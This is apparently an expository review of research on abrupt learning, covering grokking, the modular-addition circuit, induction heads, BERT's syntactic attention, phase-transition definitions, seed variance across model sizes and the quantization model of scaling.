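Two families of models could show the same smooth rise, from 0.5 to 0.97, in the probability of getting a digit right, but for different reasons. In one family, each larger model has memorised more sums. In the other, the larger models have a procedure for carrying that the smaller ones lack, and it replaces guesswork on more and more problems as the models grow. Edit distance would improve along the same gentle curve in both families, and exact match would rise sharply at the same model size, even though only the second family gains a new procedure. Smooth improvement on a metric is therefore no reason to think that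 the larger models work the same way as the smaller ones.

A sharp curve isn't good evidence for a new mechanism either. The image models had sharp curves because the scoring code applied an artificial cut-off. Even a real bend in the loss, like the one for phonetic transliteration, shows a researcher where to look inside the network but not what is there. Berti and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list against the stricter standard, which requires an internal mechanism confirmed by intervention.

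## What changes abruptly while a single network is being trained?

Training transitions happen within one network of fixed size and follow two different patterns. In *abrupt learning*, the training loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops, and performance on new examples usually improves at the same time. In *grokking*, the network fits its training examples early but succeeds on unseen examples only much later. An explanation of grokking therefore has to account for the gap between performance on seen and unseen examples. Abrupt learning can happen without this gap, for instance when experimenters generate fresh examples for every step.

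### Late success on unseen cases

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "grokking" in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the attention-based design that language models use) with about 400,000 parameters on tables of mathematical operations, such as addition and division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, counting past 96 returns you to zero, as on a clock with 97 hours. Each network trained on part of a table and was tested on the rest. The input represented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it didn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

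In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table became almost perfect on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which means it was growing more confident in wrong answers.

Power and colleagues plot the steps on a logarithmic axis, which affects how sudden the rise looks. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is a narrow band on their plot but nine tenths of the run. Part of the steepness therefore depends on the axis, as in Cho's example of accuracy and parameter count, but the delay does not. They also lengthened the delay on purpose by leaving out *weight decay*, a common procedure that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

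The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% accuracy by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the curves for seen and unseen entries stayed closer together. On some tables, networks never generalised within the time allowed. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they only memorised the entries they saw, even when trained on as much as 95% of the table, so a long plateau does not guarantee a later jump.

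### How one network adds modulo 113

These curves don't show what the network is doing before and after the rise. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for addition modulo 113. Their main network had a single layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ordinary units. It trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one *epoch*, or pass through the data. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Five runs with different random seeds behaved alike.

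Nanda and colleagues concluded from the network's parameters and activations that it turns addition into rotation around a circle. Given $a$ and $b$, the network works as follows.

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, at the angle $\theta = w_k a$ for the first number and $\varphi = w_k b$ for the second, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It represents each position by the cosine and sine of the angle. The whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
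2. It combines the two positions with the school identities for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. It adds up these cosines over five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

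A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With the five frequencies that the network uses, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The evidence for this account includes interventions as well as patterns in the weights. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while deleting all the others lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found that ten directions in the activations of the 512 units carry the sines and cosines of $a+b$. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only these raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

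Transformers can reach the same accuracy on this task with different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and others found them using either this "Clock" algorithm or another called "Pizza". The trigonometric solution also appears when images replace number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) grokked modular addition on images, encoding them as periodic features that combine by the same identities.

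### The circuit forms before the score moves

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two *progress measures* to track how much of it was already present in the saved checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for pairs it used to recall from memory. Together the measures divide the training run into three phases.

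| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary curves are flat while the network builds the general circuit that will later solve the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains why the curves don't show this progress. The network's output is the sum of its parts' contributions, and on unseen pairs the memorised part contributes noise. The general circuit's contribution grows, but the noise outweighs it until the two are comparable in strength. Weight decay then removes the memorised part, because the general circuit does the same job with smaller parameters.

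The choice of metric cannot explain this jump, because the test loss is continuous and also drops suddenly. Inside the network, the circuit forms gradually, but the memorised answers disappear more abruptly. The restricted loss bends where grokking begins, and the weights concentrate on the key frequencies quite sharply during cleanup.

Both progress measures require knowing which five frequencies to track, and one can learn that only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

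When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, training and test loss fell sharply together partway through training. The network still learned the task abruptly, but without the delay that defines grokking, so that delay depends on a training set small enough to memorise.

Grokking doesn't need a circuit either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and induced it by adding irrelevant input dimensions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They attribute the delay to the overall magnitude of the parameters. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large magnitude, but test loss is low only within a certain range, so a network can fit its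 data at a magnitude where it generalises badly and then drift slowly to a better one. A grokking curve by itself is therefore weak evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm. For modular addition, the evidence comes from analysing the weights.

### Long plateaus with no memorising

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) studied abrupt learning on a task where progress is especially hard to see. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label says whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is odd or even. The network has to find out which bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than a guess with none right, because the missing bit flips the label half of the time. Every training step used new random strings, so the network could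 not succeed by memorising examples.

A wide range of networks solved such problems anyway. Barak and colleagues tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four relevant ones, 15 main network configurations, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Most of the training curves showed a long stretch with no apparent progress, then a rapid fall in error.

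Barak and colleagues show mathematically that each training step strengthens the weights on the relevant bits a little more than the rest. If the network were searching at random for those bits, some runs should have succeeded early, but none did in a million trials. The length of the plateau also depended mainly on the starting parameters, and hardly on which examples the network received.

A stripped-down version shows how such steady strengthening can stay out of sight. Suppose that three bits matter and that the network's output is the product of those bits, written as +1 or −1, each multiplied by its own weight. If all three weights equal $w$, the output agrees with the label to a degree $w^3$. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to the product of the other two, so

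$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w(t) = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0t}.$$

Starting from $w_0 = 0.01$, the weights reach 1 at time 99. At time 90 they have grown tenfold, to 0.1, but $w^3$ is still only 0.001. Nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last tenth of the run. Exact-match scoring of a long answer involves a similar multiplication, but here the multiplication is part of the task itself, so a more lenient metric wouldn't remove it.

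Whether the error falls abruptly on a given task also depends on the network's design. In two of Barak and colleagues' configurations, both wide networks whose units raise their input to the $k$-th power, the error fell in a roughly straight line from the beginning, with no plateau.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that before the loss suddenly drops, transformers tend to repeat themselves in their outputs, and their internal representations of different positions become nearly identical. Attention to the right parts of the input increases gradually during this time, so the network is again making slow internal progress while the loss stays flat. Training and test performance on this task are practically the same throughout.

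### Induction heads

Parities and modular sums are artificial tasks, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) looked for abrupt changes in networks that learn from ordinary text, following 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning more broadly than as few-shot performance, by how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, averaged over many texts.

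In models with at least two layers, this advantage developed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models is the first 1 or 2% of the run. It grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4. This means the model went from giving the correct 500th token less than 1.2 times the probability of the correct 50th to giving it about 1.5 times. The advantage then stayed about the same, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible "bump", where it fell faster than just before and just after.

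Predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "the Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Changes that coincide like this could have a common cause. For instance, the models might learn at this point to combine several layers, which could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context. An induction head normally needs two layers, because an earlier head has to mark each token with the one before it. To check for a common cause, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single head could see this information directly. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which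 had never developed much of it, and arrived earlier in models with more layers. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In those made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning.

They had no such test for their largest models, some of which had only 15 checkpoints, and they call the evidence there correlational. So there is good evidence that induction heads cause the jump in small models, but weaker evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large ones. The evidence is weaker still for the few-shot abilities that people usually mean by "in-context learning".

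*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined the transition in a simpler setting, training two-layer transformers to label items using examples in the context. The loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction circuits formed. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had contributed directly to the predictions, but by the end, cutting that layer's direct route to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. So the network had replaced one way of doing the task with another.

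Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, get closer to predicting the timing. They prove that in a minimal version of the task, training moves the network's parameters within a space of only 19 dimensions, and they observe that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length. This rule holds for a modified transformer on a purpose-built task. As of 2023, nobody had offered a similar rule for modular addition.

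### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in masked words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues trained three copies with different seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. At intervals, they measured how well the attention patterns matched the grammatical structure of sentences, and how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The second measure is a test called BLiMP, on which guessing scores 50%.

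Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, the loss fell steeply in all three runs. The match between attention and grammar shot up at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began its own climb shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues call the two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset. They locate each at the point $t$ where the curve $f$ bends most, by maximising

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)].$$

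This formula finds the sharpest bend in a curve, but even a gentle curve has one, so finding it doesn't show that the change was abrupt. Better evidence is that the bends remained when continuous metrics replaced accuracy, and when the run was plotted against the magnitude of the parameters instead of the training step. Cho, a co-author, later required this kind of robustness in his definition of strong subjective emergence.

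To test whether the grammar skills depend on the attention structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

| Training | Loss on masked words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
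| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That seems too strong for a model that still scores 67%, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. Besides removing the structure, the penalty discourages the model from attending to the words that a grammatical judgement depends on. And across ordinary runs with different seeds, models with more syntactic attention did not have better grammar. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the sudden improvement depends on this kind of attention being available.

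In the last row of the table, briefly penalizing syntactic attention at the start of training left the model slightly better off, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, and that this strategy causes the early bend in the loss that appears at about step 6,000 when syntactic attention is suppressed. If the penalty lasted much beyond that point, syntactic attention never spiked. Lifting the penalty during the bend produced the worst models. So whether a training transition happens can depend on what the network learned a few thousand steps earlier, even when its size, data and final objective are unchanged.

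### Changes that the loss curve hides

The transitions in BERT and in Olsson and colleagues' models were large enough to show in the average loss, which is unusual. Induction heads have a visible effect because repeated words are so common. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on a loss curve. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that the model suddenly goes from guessing among ten digits to being almost always right. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to about 0, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, too little to notice. A loss curve can therefore be smooth even when many particular skills change abruptly.

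For the same reason, people look for transitions with more specialised measures. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report such a transition. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in about a million characters of Shakespeare, repeating the training five times with different seeds. At each checkpoint they had it generate 30,000 characters, and counted the resulting words as correct if they occurred in the training text and incorrect otherwise. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Two statistics on how evenly the words were spread through the text also changed sharply, but the training and validation losses stayed smooth.

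Hong and Hong argue that several continuous measures changing at once can't be an artefact of scoring. This doesn't follow, because by their description the model normally generated text *greedily*, always choosing the single most probable next character, and that choice is itself a cut-off. If the probability of "o" after "y" rises from 49% to 51% at the expense of one rival, the output switches from never containing "yo" at that point to always containing it, and every later character changes too. Measures that are continuous functions of the text can therefore jump when the model's probabilities change only slightly. The measures also aren't independent, since they all come from the same generated words.

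They also date the transition inconsistently. They place it at steps 230 to 250, but describe step 300 as still approaching it and step 350 as coinciding with the sharp changes in the statistics. The model clearly went from fragments to words in a fairly short time. One could measure how suddenly its predictions changed by tracking the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of words from the training text, without sampling from the model.

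### What physicists require of a phase transition

Most of the studies above use the term "phase transition" or "phase change". Chen and colleagues say that they use it interchangeably with "breakthroughs", "breaks" and "emergence", while Olsson and colleagues compare their window only tentatively to melting ice. In physics, the term has a stricter meaning. The experimenter sets a *control parameter*, such as temperature, and an *order parameter*, such as the density of water as it boils, describes the collective state of the system. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps when the control parameter passes a critical value. In a continuous transition, it grows from zero without a jump, and fluctuations in the system become unboundedly large at the critical point. In both cases, some property of the system has a true singularity at the critical value, meaning that the property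 jumps, or that it or one of its derivatives becomes infinite.

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. The thermodynamic properties of a finite system with finitely many possible states come from a sum with one smooth, positive term per state, and such a sum cannot produce a break. As the system grows, the change becomes steeper, and it becomes singular in the limit of infinite size. (Zhao's "emergence candidates" have the same form.) A litre of water has more than $10^{25}$ molecules, so nobody notices the difference. Physicists who simulate small systems have to account for it. They use *finite-size scaling*, which means repeating the simulation at several sizes and checking that the transition narrows as the theory predicts.

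Hong and Hong list finite-size scaling as future work. Olsson and colleagues found the same window in models of many sizes, but they had as few as 15 checkpoints for the large ones, so their data can hardly show whether the window narrows as models grow. Treating the training step as a control parameter is also a problem, because a network at step 10,000 is still changing, whereas water can be held at 99 degrees until it settles and can be cooled again.

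Some theoretical results come much closer to the physicists' sense of a phase transition. Barak and colleagues prove that in an idealised network learning parities, the share of training time with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the problem gets larger. With time measured as a fraction of the whole run, the error curve approaches a step. The definition requires this kind of limit, although time is still an odd control parameter. Hong and Hong review work from the 1990s that found sharp thresholds in very simple networks as the ratio of training examples to weights, which an experimenter can set, passes a critical value. They also describe an analysis by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking in a two-layer network as a first-order transition, in which a memorising state and a generalising one exchange stability. But they also report a caution from Bahri and others that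 deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, where "phase transition" is more of a metaphor.

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids the problem of time by leaving the training process out. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every possible setting of the network's parameters and updates these probabilities on $n$ examples. Take a region $i$ of the possible settings, containing solutions of one kind. To a good approximation, the region's free energy is

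$$F_i(n) \approx nL_i + \lambda_i \log n,$$

where $L_i$ is the lowest average loss in the region and $\lambda_i$ measures how complex its best solutions are. The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability, and the odds between two regions are $e^{F_2-F_1}$. A phase transition, in the Bayesian sense, happens when growing data makes the probability move from one region to another.

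For example, suppose region 1 holds a simple solution and region 2 a more complex one, and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and its $\lambda$ lower by 5. With 3,000 examples, the odds favor the simple solution by more than 20,000 to 1. With 5,500, they favor the complex one by about 150,000 to 1. The odds are even at about 4,170 examples, and it takes roughly 1,000 examples to go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 for the complex one. If both differences were ten times as large, the odds would be even at the same number of examples, but the same shift would take only about 100. A physicist would look for this kind of narrowing in a larger system.

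Here the control parameter is the number of examples, which an experimenter can choose freely, and the order parameter is the share of the probability in a region. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the number of examples stayed the same from epoch 1 to epoch 40,000, so the ideal learner's probabilities would not have changed. By this definition, the jump at around epoch 10,000 is not a phase transition. To look for one, a researcher would have to compare networks trained on different fractions of the addition table, each for long enough to settle.

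## Are the jumps between model sizes caused by abrupt changes during training?

A curve showing an emergent ability plots one finished model at each size, so it doesn't show what happened during training. If every model learns a skill abruptly, and larger models tend to learn it earlier, then stopping all the runs at the same step will produce a jump in performance between small and large models, because most of the large models will have learned the skill by then and most of the small ones won't.

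For example, suppose that the smallest network in a family typically needs 400,000 steps to acquire some skill, and that each doubling of size halves that number. The number also varies by chance between runs of the same size, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Every run stops at step 100,000.

| Size, relative to the smallest | Median step at which the skill arrives | Share of runs that have the skill at step 100,000 |
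|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 8 | 50,000 | 84% |
| 16 | 25,000 | 98% |

The success rate climbs gradually with size, but a researcher who trains one network of each size can't see this, because each network either has the skill or lacks it. About four times in five, the five results will form a single jump from failure to success. In the remaining cases, a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Training twice as long would move the whole pattern down by one size.

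### Hundreds of seeds at every size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for the hidden success rate by training many networks of each size. (A different Zhao wrote *From Approximation to Emergence*.) In their main experiment, 200 small transformers of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. At three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, the scores suddenly split into a low cluster and a high one. As the networks grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at one size, and a researcher who trains only one network per size will usually get a score close to the most common one.

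The size at which most runs succeed can therefore be considerably larger than the smallest size at which any run does. Published curves show something like the larger size. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but a lucky run might have learned it at a much smaller size, though nobody has trained enough models of that kind to find out.

A changing success rate can also make average scores fall as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a counting task, using 250 seeds per size. In some size ranges, larger networks had lower average accuracy only because fewer runs succeeded; the successful runs did not get worse. The same effect may explain some of the tasks Wei cites where scores fall before they rise.

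These scores counted only exact matches, so the scoring method could have produced the clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any single token of each answer and averaged it over the test questions. The two clusters still appeared, even though this measure has no cut-off and does not multiply many probabilities together.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from Alibaba, and randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer. They did this 80 times for each condition, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the model with half a billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25%, which is the score for guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters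 consistently scored around 25% or higher. A statistical test confirmed that the smaller model's loss on the answers also formed two clusters, whereas its loss on general text formed only one.

But the cluster near 0% consists of models that failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. In the 2022 survey, the small models already scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, and the jump was upward from there. The Qwen experiment shows that whether a small model learns to answer in the required format can depend on luck, but this is a different skill from knowing the answers. The runs also shared nearly all their starting parameters, so they may vary less than independent runs would.

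A third experiment casts doubt on the idea that failed runs simply stopped too early. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which is to move the main verb's auxiliary, and a wrong rule, which is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, the 80 runs with three layers clustered around 70%, while most runs with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. The networks that scored 0% had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The addition networks also trained until they had converged on the lengths they practised on, so the ones that failed had learned a method that worked for 35 digits but not for 40.

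Zhao and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a jump between model sizes can hide a gradually changing success rate. We can't infer from their experiments that the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, because luck seems to have determined which solution each network found. To learn when a model acquires a skill during training, one has to look at checkpoints.

### Finding the step at which a skill arrives

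Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used the Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues had extended, with five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. Each task is a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, a string appears in full and then again without its last token, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are repeating a word fragment seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient of an action.

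They count a skill as present if the correct token is the model's most probable one at the final checkpoint. If it is, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where this was true, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This only works if a model never loses the skill once it has it, and they report that this held in practice.

All ten runs learned the copying task at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The made-up numbers in the table above show the same pattern. The probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. This probability is continuous, so the cut-off created by choosing the most probable token doesn't fully explain the jump. Later checkpoints are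 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within less than 1% of the run.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the skill to the first one with it. They ran both on the same prompt, then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time. This changed only where the earlier head attended, not what it did with the information it found there. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Copying the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the gain between the two checkpoints. For the copying task, these included a head that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied, much like the two heads of an induction circuit.

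This intervention links the sudden gain to a specific change inside the network. The earlier checkpoint could do most of the rest of the task but attended to the wrong positions. The measured effect is probably too large, though, because the 16 heads were chosen for raising the probability on the same prompt used to measure the result. An attention pattern also carries over some of the work of earlier layers, which help determine where a head attends.

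Using single prompts is a more serious limitation. Baherwani and colleagues report in an appendix that different examples of one task become solvable at different steps, so there may be no single step at which a model "learns to copy". They also compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts in the largest models. The overlap averaged nearly five times the level expected by chance, though in one of the seven runs it was barely above chance. They suggest that a network could learn the copying procedure all at once but learn separately when to apply it.

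### Why larger models might learn it sooner

Nobody knows the right attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task in which it is known. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, as in the problems of Barak and colleagues. Those three bits come from the same three positions throughout training, out of 560 possible triples.

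A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned the task in jumps. In the jump examined closely, the loss on one output bit fell to zero while two heads switched from attending almost evenly to attending to the relevant input bits. The order and timing of the jumps differed between seeds. Adding a bonus to every head's attention to the relevant bits made the network learn smoothly and almost immediately. With eight relevant bits instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished learning in under 1,000 with it. The plateau therefore came from the difficulty of learning which bits to attend to.

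More heads consistently helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so having more of them improves the odds that one finds it. If this is right, it would explain why larger models acquire such skills earlier. Barak and colleagues found that networks learning a single parity do not search at random, but both could be true if heads differ in their starting parameters and having more heads makes a good start more likely.

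More layers did not help, however. On the bit task, networks with eight or twelve layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps what a single-layer network could learn. So even within this paper, larger models do not always learn earlier, and it matters which dimension of the model grows. Baherwani and colleagues also warn that their language models all have under a billion parameters, that the skills are elementary, and that heads whose attention depends on the content of a text, such as induction heads, may behave differently from those in the bit task.

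### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

One rare skill can arrive abruptly without visibly disturbing the average loss, as Olsson and colleagues remarked of arithmetic. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, went further and proposed that the whole smooth curve is the sum of many such jumps. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, or *quanta*, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequency with which the text calls for the $k$-th piece follows a power law:

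$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha>0,$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one piece, and that its loss is $b$ before the network has that piece and $a$ afterwards. With the first $n$ pieces learned, the average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

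For example, suppose $\alpha=1$ and each piece lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

| Pieces learned | Average loss above the floor | Drop in average loss from the latest piece | Drop on the tokens that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.012 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.0121 | 0.00012 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00122 | 0.0000012 | 2 |

On a plot, the average would look like a smooth power law, falling tenfold for every tenfold increase in the number of pieces. Performance on a test that depends only on piece 500 would jump from failure to success between a model with room for 300 pieces and one with room for 1,000. Performance on a test that draws on pieces 50, 200, 500 and 900 would improve more gradually.

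Michaud and colleagues checked this on 500 parity problems that appeared in the training data with power-law frequencies. Small networks learned individual problems suddenly, both over training and across sizes, while the average loss fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this contrast on 64 such problems and found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single problem. When they also let problems depend on one another, the loss on a problem that needed two pieces fell in two steps, pausing about halfway after the network had learned only the first piece.

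Both experiments used tasks designed as sets of separate problems, and it is much less certain that language is made up of separate problems. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens drops at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improves at several. They can explain this by saying that most tokens need several pieces, but they call discreteness probably their "riskiest assumption" and grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the pieces only after training, and that many do not match a skill a person would recognise.

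Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a validation text and found that most of a token's improvement falls within a limited stretch of training. They then gave every token the same average-shaped drop, keeping only the differences in timing, and could still reproduce how fast the overall loss fell as they varied training steps, the amount of data or model size. The fits show that a smooth average is compatible with very uneven progress on individual tokens, but they do not alone prove that learning is discrete, because an S-curve can fit a fairly gradual decline as well as a sudden one.

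One of their observations is hard to reconcile with the idea that skills arrive at random moments. In three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds, the same token's loss fell at nearly the same point in training each time. Baherwani and colleagues found wide differences between seeds, but in smaller models and on a few purpose-made prompts. Timing may vary less in larger models or on ordinary text, but no one has yet run both tests on the same models. The proposed link between training and size doesn't depend on how much timing varies. If it hardly varied, every run would cross from failure to success at about the same size, and the jump would be easier to predict.

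The quantization model also explains the jump with size differently from the start of this section. In the model, extra parameters make room for more pieces but do not speed up learning, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts quite accurately how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. In a related model by Nam and others, which *Position* describes, the sudden gain during training follows from the equations, but the model assumes that a network of a given size can use only the most frequent skills. Neither model explains why a skill should need a network of a particular size.

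### Could grokking and emergent abilities have one mechanism?

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, conjecture that they do. Their theory starts from weight decay. Suppose that a network can fit its training data in two ways, by a shortcut that needs large parameters or by a structured solution that needs smaller ones, and that it finds the shortcut first. Weight decay then shrinks the parameters by a constant fraction per step until the network reaches the structured solution. If $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ are the sums of the squared parameters for the shortcut and the structured solution, the delay is roughly

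$$T \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of shrinkage, which for plain gradient descent is the learning rate times the strength of weight decay. In grokking, one trains a single network until this time has passed. For emergent abilities, Truong and Truong suggest that the ratio $V_{\text{sc}}/V_{\text{st}}$ gets smaller as models grow. With $\gamma = 0.00001$, a ratio of 10 means a delay of about 230,000 steps and a ratio of 4 about 139,000. If training stops at 143,000 steps, as in Pythia, only the model with the smaller ratio would make the switch in time.

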